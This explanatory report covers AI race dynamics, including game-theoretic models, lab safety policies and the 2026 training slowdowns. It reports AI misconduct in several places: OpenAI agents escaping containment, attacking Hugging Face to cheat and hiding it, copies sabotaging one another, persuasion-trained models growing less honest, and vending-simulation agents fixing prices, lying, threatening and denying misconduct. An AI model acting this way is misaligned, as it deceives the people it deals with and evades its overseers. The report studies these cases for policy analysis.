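|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand. Once they know, a close race forces the leader to give up nearly all its precautions. Close races are common because the average gap in capability between the top two teams is only µ/(n + 1), where µ is the whole range of capability and n is the number of teams. The gap is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

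Whether the risk is higher when teams know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other parameters. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 4, the risk is 8% if teams know only their own capability and 23% if they know everyone's. When teams know only their own capability, only a weak team cuts corners, and it wins only if its rival is weak too. When they know everyone's, even two very capable teams will both cut corners if they are close in capability.

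The same reasoning explains when extra teams lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, with e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. At low values of µ, extra teams still raise the risk.

The result about information depends on the strong assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees a win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck, so a small lead only improves a team's chances. They find that public information is less risky than private information, except when small leads are highly decisive. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from teams that learn they are close. Real AI development involves plenty of luck, so the warning against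 sharing information is probably the least reliable part of the 2013 model.

### Does adding rivals make the race worse?

In the model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), a race is most dangerous with two teams, at least when the prize is small compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Every team has a product to compete with, and the least careful team determines the risk for everyone. A team that is more careful than its rivals loses ground without making anyone safer, so all the teams end up as careful as the most reckless one wants to be. The benefit from being slightly more reckless is smaller when there are more teams, because a small advantage is less likely to change who wins. For n teams, this benefit is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two teams and 0.16 for five.

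*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reaches a different result. In its model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

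They also find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. With fewer firms, each can expect to benefit from building it. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three work, quotes Dziuda as saying that firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer from a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win.

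For example, suppose two firms could each build AGI. The winner gains 100, the loser gains nothing, and each firm loses 100 in a catastrophe. If one firm builds AGI alone, the chance of catastrophe is 60%, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, and it would rather not start. But if its rival is going ahead, staying out has an expected payoff of −60. Joining raises the chance of catastrophe to 70% and gives the firm an even chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 100 = −55. Both firms therefore race and expect −55 each, although each would get 0 if neither built AGI.

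More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can pursue both speed and safety. Above the critical number, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded industry and increase it in one with two or three firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

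These models differ on how the number of firms affects safety because they rest on different assumptions about where the danger comes from and what adding a firm does. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a new firm takes resources from the others, while in Polborn's it mainly makes each firm's shortcuts less likely to decide who wins. It seems unwise to rely on any general claim that fewer firms are safer, except that a firm with no rivals is not in a race.

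In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate two reasons for labs to hurry. One is the prize for being first. The other is that a catastrophe would ruin every lab, so each lab bears only part of the harm its own speed causes. This second reason would make labs hurry somewhat even if being first won them nothing. In Gan's scenario, labs decide how much computing power to use to make AI more capable as it advances from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field.

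| Scenario | Length of this period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |

Removing the prize for speed closes about 91% of the gap between racing and following a common rule, but only 39% if each lab already has to count all the harm its own research adds. The average of the two is 65% when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, and 44% when that chance is 25%.

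These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would use half their computing power for research, which largely guarantees that the contest will look important. The common rule is also extreme, since labs would use only 0.06% of their computing power to improve their models. Still, the exercise shows that some of the danger would remain if several labs stopped caring who came first.

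### How people behave in a race

In these models, teams calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a race game for money. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of these participants, from 172 pairs.

Each participant ran a company that raced against one other. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won a large prize but could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of the company's choices that were unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

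Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, and that their willingness to gamble in a separate task would predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations between the groups. Participants in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more.

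A rival's last move had the clearest influence on people's choices. A participant who had played safe had 84% higher odds of choosing the unsafe option after a rival's unsafe move, which would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. When both had just played safe, each step a participant was behind raised the odds by 34%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 57%.

The effect of falling behind is much less certain than the paper's title suggests. It is barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounts for each participant's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that doesn't. After a participant's own unsafe move, the pattern was slightly reversed. Both this effect and the response to rivals come from exploratory analyses, which Fernández Domingos and Han ran after their original predictions failed. The response to rivals is more convincing because it is significant in every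 version of their main analysis that includes it. A race to the bottom also requires this response, because each competitor must lower its standards when the others lower theirs.

### What automation does to each parameter

Automation could change the number of firms, and it could also give separate firms managers that make the same choices, as the copies do in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a copy of the same AI manages every team in the 2013 model, and each copy knows that the others will choose as it does. A copy that lowered its safety level by ε would expect all the others to do the same, so its chance of winning would stay at 1/n. Every copy would therefore choose complete safety, because lowering it would only raise the risk of disaster.

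Current models don't seem to reason this way reliably, since Anthropic's copies sabotaged one another when their tasks conflicted. Models that think alike could also all be reckless together. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play the game that Fernández Domingos and Han gave to people. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. People's play fell into eleven common patterns, while all of Opus 5's games fell into two. If one model managed every lab, the choice of model could matter more than the number of labs.

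An owner could also change a model's behaviour by changing its instructions. In races with three to five players, Pham and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano descriptions of the company's executive that ranged from cautious to bold about taking risks. When the model was in the lead, it made unsafe choices 6% of the time with the most cautious descriptions and 63% of the time with the boldest. These choices may not reflect much understanding of the game. The one small model that Pham and colleagues tested thoroughly for comprehension recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time.

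Enmity between labs has a personal part and a financial part, and automation affects them differently. The personal part could shrink, because an AI manager needn't care about status or old grudges. If the same investors held equal stakes in every lab and the managers served them faithfully, enmity would be close to zero. But the financial part could grow. Today, an engineer at a losing lab can get a job at the winning one. If AI does nearly all paid work, the owners of a losing lab will have no wages to fall back on. Which effect is larger depends on how widely people spread their investments and how generous public payments are.

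How much a developer gains by skipping safety work depends on how long that work takes and how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every year, a rival that skips three months of tests ends up with a system about 1.2 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the rival's system is 8 times as capable. AI testers that finished the same work in a week would reduce that advantage to about 1.2 times. So automation needn't increase the alignment tax, the extra cost or delay of making a system aligned, as long as it speeds up testing as much as research. Tests that need human judgment or months of real-world use would leave a developer much further behind rivals that skip them.

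Automation could also make the teams more alike. If every lab has equally good AI researchers, the range of capabilities shrinks, and so does µ. With two teams and e = 1, reducing µ from 1 to 0.5 raises the risk from 50% to 75%. Armstrong and colleagues note that when µ is close to zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Faster copying would reduce the benefit of shortcuts. Gan shows that if every lab published its findings about capability immediately, labs would slow down to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish with delays and keep some of their work secret. Requiring more safety work also reduces the risk, but labs partly offset the gain by racing harder. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls from 75% to 54%.

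Information about rivals includes whether they have stopped as well as how capable they are. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop for good. When the danger is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can quickly see that the other has stopped, both eventually stop. If each is slow to find out, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium.

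AI could speed up this kind of monitoring, for example by checking a rival's data centres around the clock. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm cannot easily restart after stopping because it would have to rebuild its teams, whereas an automated lab could save its AI researchers to disk and restart them the next day. Its rivals would have to monitor it for as long as the pause lasted, and proof that it had stopped on one day would be much less useful.

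### Why the race depends on beliefs about what comes after

The argument requires at least two teams, a reward for winning, and a dangerous system at the end. The race takes place before full automation, so competition doesn't have to continue afterward. In Gan's scenario, AI can already do the engineering when the race begins, and three labs finish the race in 18 months. People could still own those labs and choose their strategies even if they no longer wrote any of the code.

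But teams have to estimate the size of the prize from what they expect to happen after the race. If they expect many firms to have similar AI within a year, they lose little by coming second and e is small. If they expect the winner to dominate permanently, e is close to 1. With five teams, µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 0% at e = 0.2, 60% at e = 0.5 and 80% at e = 1. The race is therefore most dangerous, and this argument about human competition strongest, when the teams expect the race to end that competition.

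Researchers still disagree about how quickly one AI would have to improve to leave its rivals behind, but a lopsided economy could also develop more slowly. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models two economies in which AGI can replace human workers completely. The leader's better technology is used more widely, which produces experience that improves the technology and income that pays for more hardware. In some simulations the follower catches up because technology spreads or investment takes time, while in others even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The parameters that determine the outcome are very uncertain, so winning the race could plausibly bring either a large advantage or a small one.

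*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, since it isn't obvious that the winner would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. Teams may still race even if this makes racing unwise, and their precautions will depend on what they believe about the prize. If five teams believe e is 1 when it is really 0.2, they will accept an 80% risk of disaster to win a prize that doesn't justify any risk. Convincing evidence that followers can catch up would make the race safer even if nothing else changed.

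Another way to shrink the prize is to share it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest joint projects, shared technology and agreement on common aims. Suppose the winner in the two-firm example had to pay the loser $2 billion. The firms would then earn $8 billion and $6 billion, and e would fall from 0.6 to 0.25. With µ = 1 and no information about capabilities, the risk of disaster would fall from 17% to zero. But the payment would come after the race, so it would reduce the risk only if each firm believed that a court or government could still collect it from a winner that might by then control much of the economy.

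## Market pressure to release unsafe systems

In the race models, developers compete for a single prize at the end. Real AI companies also earn money before then, and their earnings from one system help pay for the next. A company that delays a release for more safety tests may therefore lose a few months of sales and have less money to develop its next system.

### From customers to the next model

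Customers buy the model that does the most for its price. The developer spends their payments, along with money from investors who expect larger payments later, on chips and data centres. With more computing power, the developer trains a better model, which attracts more customers.

How much a delay hurts depends on how strongly one round of this circle affects the next. Suppose a firm holds back a model, loses some customers and earns 10% less than it would have. It then buys 10% less computing power, so its next model is weaker. Let g be the fraction of the shortfall that carries over to the next model's revenue. If g is 0.5, revenue is 5% short in the next round and 2.5% short in the one after. As long as g is below 1, the losses add up to

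10% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10% / (1 − g)

of one round's revenue, which is 20% here. If g is 1.2, the shortfall grows to 12%, then 14.4%, and reaches about 25% in the fifth round after the delay. Only in that case does a short delay cost the firm its place for good. It is hard to tell from outside which side of 1 a real company is on.

Investors can reduce or increase the harm a delay does to a firm. If they see the delay as temporary, they can replace the lost revenue and the firm catches up. If they see it as a sign of weakness, they withhold money just when sales are falling. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the market strongly discourages slowing down. He notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above $1 trillion, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their chief executives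 called for a slowdown. A delay that knocked 1% off a $1 trillion valuation would cost shareholders $10 billion.

When chips are scarce, attracting more customers adds less to an AI company's revenue. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because its Astra model was using so much computing power. A company that is already turning customers away loses less by delaying a product that would attract more of them. But it also has to divide its chips between customers, training and safety research, so safety testing takes computing power from work that earns money.

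Not all of this market pressure depends on people. Purchasing software could choose between AI suppliers as well as a manager can, and it would probably switch sooner, which would raise g. A fund run by AI might react to a delay much as a human fund manager does. Employees are harder to remove from the argument, because developers compete to hire researchers and researchers can object to what their employers do.

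Competition for researchers can favour caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. He says that after a few recruits do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, so his company benefits from this account, and he gives no figures. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Since Amodei concedes that a company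 can promote good practices from second place, Mowshowitz doubts that this trade-off is worthwhile.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies' own safety policies contain some of the clearest evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets conditions for developing and releasing more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

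In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, and that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in *PC Gamer*). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't seem to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

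A narrower commitment remains in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". While Anthropic has a lead, it promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. The promised delay therefore lasts no longer than the lead, and Anthropic promises no delay if it is level with its rivals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, keeps an appendix with the same title.

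OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

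OpenAI's charter, however, contains an older promise to leave the race under one condition. If a safety-conscious project with good values gets close to AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project" (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). But OpenAI would have to decide that a rival deserved its help.

Whether it is reasonable to weaken safeguards because a rival has done so depends on the danger. If the danger is that a criminal uses AI to build a weapon, a second system with equally weak safeguards adds little risk, because the criminal can already use the rival's. If the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, the second system could escape even if the rival's never does. If each system independently has a 5% chance of causing disaster this way, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%.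 OpenAI's condition about overall risk should rule out weakening safeguards in that case, provided the company applies it strictly while losing customers.

These clauses also let the least careful firm set the standard. If three firms have safeguards worth 90, 80 and 50 on some scale, a clause like OpenAI's would allow the two more careful firms to drop to 51. They could go no lower, so this race to the bottom is milder than one in which every firm abandons all precautions. But it works much like Polborn's model, in which every team ends up about as careful as the most reckless one.

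Critics took the 2026 revision as proof that voluntary promises fail under pressure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments and some stopped giving any weight to AI companies' commitments of this kind. Anthropic did weaken a written promise and cited its competitors as the main reason. This is strong evidence that rivalry affects safety rules, but weaker evidence that it affects safety itself. To show that competition made a particular model more dangerous, one would need to know what safeguards Anthropic would have used without rivals.

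### The slowdowns of 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Martin writes that they did so to cheat on their assigned tasks and concealed their behaviour. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped. Because the model was unreleased, a rushed release cannot explain its escape. Competition may still have rushed the training and testing, and a rule that covers only releases would not slow those down.

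In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its rivals did. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. According to Martin, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day.

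Anthropic then announced a delay of its own. On November 30, Amodei said the company had postponed training its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment. It also moved more than 100 technical employees away from making models more capable. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's task lengths do, a rival that kept training during those six weeks could handle tasks about 30% longer by the end of them. That is a noticeable lead, but the company that paused could probably catch up.

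Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help build later models, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). That is about an eighth of METR's doubling time, so the wait will do little to slow progress unless Anthropic lengthens it.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI wants AI companies to follow the same rules so that careful ones don't fall behind. It says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive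 cost". But it has not said where the limits should start, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI also wants competition to continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that commercial competition drives progress and helps to prevent a concentration of power.

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four words that actually appear. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A model that narrowed each choice to four equally likely words would get the same score. Lower scores are better, and researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. Under the proposal, a company would not train past a certain score until it could understand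 and monitor its models well enough.

Kaplan (2026) replied to this suggestion on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing Anthropic's own scores and offering to work on shared measures. But he doubts that loss can serve as a limit on its own, because it measures a model before reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches the model to write code and solve scientific problems. Companies could therefore stay within the limit while putting more effort into reinforcement learning. He also thinks the score is easy to game.

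Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under such a cap on perplexity. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once a cap gave companies a strong reason to find other ways to improve.

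OpenAI made a small sacrifice by publishing the scores. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that doing so gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

### Whether competitors can keep slowing down

These episodes count against the simplest version of the argument, in which no company will slow down unless all its rivals do. OpenAI paused its training while Anthropic carried on, and Anthropic later delayed its next model without waiting for OpenAI to do the same. Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, and Amodei says Anthropic has at times given up "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead.

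A less generous reading is that restraint benefits the companies that practise it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown and was preparing to sell shares. A leading company may gain from a rule that keeps every company in its current position. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026), Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, similarly complains that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

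Self-interest explains Anthropic's position better than OpenAI's, since according to Karpf, OpenAI was losing. But OpenAI had other reasons to slow down. Its agents had just caused a public accident, and it didn't have enough chips to serve everyone who wanted to subscribe. Altman also said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares, which is a bigger sacrifice than praising a rival's essay.

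Delays motivated by self-interest would be no less useful, but they would be less reliable, because a company that slows down while ahead may speed up again when a rival gets close, as Anthropic's policy on competitors allows. The delays of 2026 are too short to test this. They show that companies will delay by some weeks, but not whether any of them would accept being overtaken.

### Why antitrust law makes agreements difficult

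If each company is willing to slow down only when the others do, the obvious solution is an agreement to slow down together, but antitrust law makes this risky. US law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output, fix prices or divide up markets, and an agreement to delay new models looks a lot like a restriction of output.

Companies that agree to limit competition may not be able to use safety as a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that Congress had already chosen competition, so the society could not defend the ban by claiming that competition was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to delay a launch might have to make a similar argument.

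Felstead thinks the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies from cooperating, even when their plans are legal. In 2024 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew joint guidelines in which they had acknowledged that competitors sometimes need to collaborate, leaving companies with less guidance. The same year, Anthropic asked for clarification on which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits.

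The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, share some safety information. Exchanging test methods or accident reports doesn't by itself keep a product from customers, though companies may have to leave out commercially sensitive details. A company can also admit evaluators without any agreement with its competitors. A joint promise to stop development at a certain threshold is much closer to what the law prohibits. This may be why the two chief executives sounded so different in September. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), while Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

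Exempting AI companies from competition law entirely would be unwise. Firms that agreed on launch dates for the sake of safety could use the same meetings to keep prices high, and limits on new models could protect the current leaders from newcomers. Felstead suggests narrower changes, such as clearer guidance from regulators and legal protection for specified kinds of safety cooperation, modelled on existing rules for joint research. Governments could also set the limits themselves, so that companies wouldn't need to make agreements with each other.

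### Employees as a brake

Researchers can slow a company down by refusing to work on a system, telling outsiders about it or resigning. Each of these hurts the company while their skills are scarce. Constantin reports that in July 2026, 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help slow the pace of AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to headlines collected by The AI Daily Brief.

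On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Curi and colleagues report that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Within a week, the heads of the leading companies were calling for a slowdown. ABC News links their statements to Coxon's resignation, and Siddiqui mentions resignations and researchers' warnings as background to Altman's discussion of a joint pause.

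The timing is suggestive, but Amodei gave other reasons, and OpenAI had paused some of its training weeks before Coxon left. Public warnings from respected researchers probably made it easier for chief executives to say what some of them already believed. Employees don't always push for caution, since those who own shares gain when their company grows quickly.

### What automation changes

If automation leaves only one AI company, it faces no pressure from rivals to release unsafe systems, though delaying a release still postpones its owners' profits. Customers who dislike the delay cannot switch to a competitor whose model their payments would improve. The company also needs no agreement with rivals to delay a release, so the antitrust problem disappears.

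With two or three companies left, the pressure could be as strong as it is now. Purchasing software might move every customer to a better model within hours of its release. And if a company relied on its computing power for most of its research as well as for serving customers, each lost sale would reduce its ability to improve its next model more than it does today. Humans slow this cycle of lost sales and weaker models, because human customers take time to switch and a company that loses revenue still has its human researchers.

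Automated labour would also remove the restraint that employees place on companies. An AI doing research might refuse a dangerous task, but its owner could change its instructions, retrain it or use a different model. It would have no scarce skills to take to a competitor. Automation would also remove one of the main reasons to expect Amodei's race to the top, since a company that no longer hires researchers needn't worry about why they turn down its jobs.

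Even AI workers that want to act safely may check one another less than a single worker checks itself. Psychologists call a similar effect in people diffusion of responsibility. When several people could deal with a problem, each is less likely to act because somebody else might. In *Worse Together*, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell sharply as their teams grew, though their task was to share a computing budget, not to check for dangers.

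Extra workers can make a missed check more likely if each of them checks less often. If one agent checks a system 90% of the time, the chance of a missed check is 10%. If five agents each check only 30% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that none of them checks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If the five are copies that all skip the same checks, the chance is 70%.

An automated company could try to prevent this by making one agent responsible for the checks. But an agent that works for the owner can only restore the checks the owner wants. It does not replace an employee who goes public with an objection to the owner's decision.

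Amodei's embedded evaluators might do some of that work. They would have offices, badges and company laptops, and could report what they saw, but would not depend on the company for their careers. They could therefore keep their influence even if the company no longer needed human labour, as long as it kept letting them in or a law required it to.

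## Misuse by rival firms and by individuals

A firm under competitive pressure might skip a safety test or, worse, use AI to deceive customers, steal a competitor's secrets, sabotage its computers or break the law in some other way. People call this misuse, but they also use the word when a person or small group uses AI to kill many people or shut down a country's hospitals. The firm wants a larger share of a market, while the attacker may want money, revenge or political change, and could want it just as much if the economy contained only one firm.

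### When cheating pays

Suppose a wrongful act would earn a firm G, the authorities would catch it with probability p, and the penalty would be F. A firm that cares only about profit commits the act when

G > p × F

Rivals mainly affect G. Say a phone maker could sell 100,000 more phones by exaggerating their battery life, at a profit of $50 each. Of those buyers, 80,000 would otherwise have bought a competitor's phone, and 20,000 would have bought nothing. The lie is worth $5 million to a firm with rivals, but only $1 million to a monopolist, which already has the 80,000. If p is 10% and F is $20 million, the expected penalty is $2 million, so only the firm with rivals lies. But monopolists usually earn more on each sale. At a profit of $150 a phone, the lie would be worth $3 million to the monopolist, and it would lie too.

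A firm with no competitors has no reason to steal trade secrets or sabotage a factory, so these acts depend on rivalry much more than fraud does.

### Training models to win customers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether training a model to win people over makes it less honest. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who commented on both versions and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning that had led to it. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

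GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false or harmful content. The table gives some results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%, in percentage points.

| Task | Model | Gain (points) | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
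| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, and both rose on average. The models misbehaved even though they were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

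The evidence on sales is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Llama's increase amounts to about three more false pitches in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of the checks the rate was identical before and after training. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that raised sales by 6.3% raised deception by 5.7%.

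When El and Zou described the audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, false sales pitches and populism still increased, by an average of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The most striking result, a near-tripling of false posts by Qwen, shrank to a 77% increase with the second audience. Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the training worked on humans, but this doesn't show that they were responding to the false claims.

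The training itself does not involve rivalry between firms. Both versions of each message came from the same model, and a monopolist could train a model in the same way by testing its advertisements on customers. The model becomes less honest because the training rewards whatever persuades people. Competition makes firms more eager to use such training, but suppliers can refuse to provide it. OpenAI's training service rejected El and Zou's election data, but El and Zou found no similar restriction on sales or social media.

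El and Zou expect that AI agents will increasingly do the buying too. A seller would then train its model to persuade those agents, and a person might never see the false claim that led to a purchase. If the buying agent was acting for a person, that person would still lose money.

### AI agents running simulated businesses

An agent that runs a whole business has more ways to cheat than one that writes advertisements. Harvard Gazette (2026) describes experiments in which the researchers Jung and Soltes gave each agent $500 and a small stock of crisps and soft drinks. The agents had to find suppliers, set prices and handle complaints, either alone or in a market of four. The agents' misconduct ranged from questionable refund refusals to possible crimes.

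Price-fixing was not the only misconduct in Andon Labs' vending machine tests. Claude Opus 4.6 deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later in the simulation, according to Futurism. Opus 5 lied to suppliers about better offers, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds and put threats in its business emails, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. Opus 5 finished with a record profit of $11,182. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes another Claude model's plan to make a competitor depend on it for stock so it could dictate the competitor's prices. Opus 4.8 had largely given up such tactics, so they don't steadily increase or decrease with each new model.

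Some of these tricks, such as sending competitors to bad suppliers, require a rival seller, but others, such as refusing a refund, don't. Fable 5 also told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price, which works only if the supplier has competitors.

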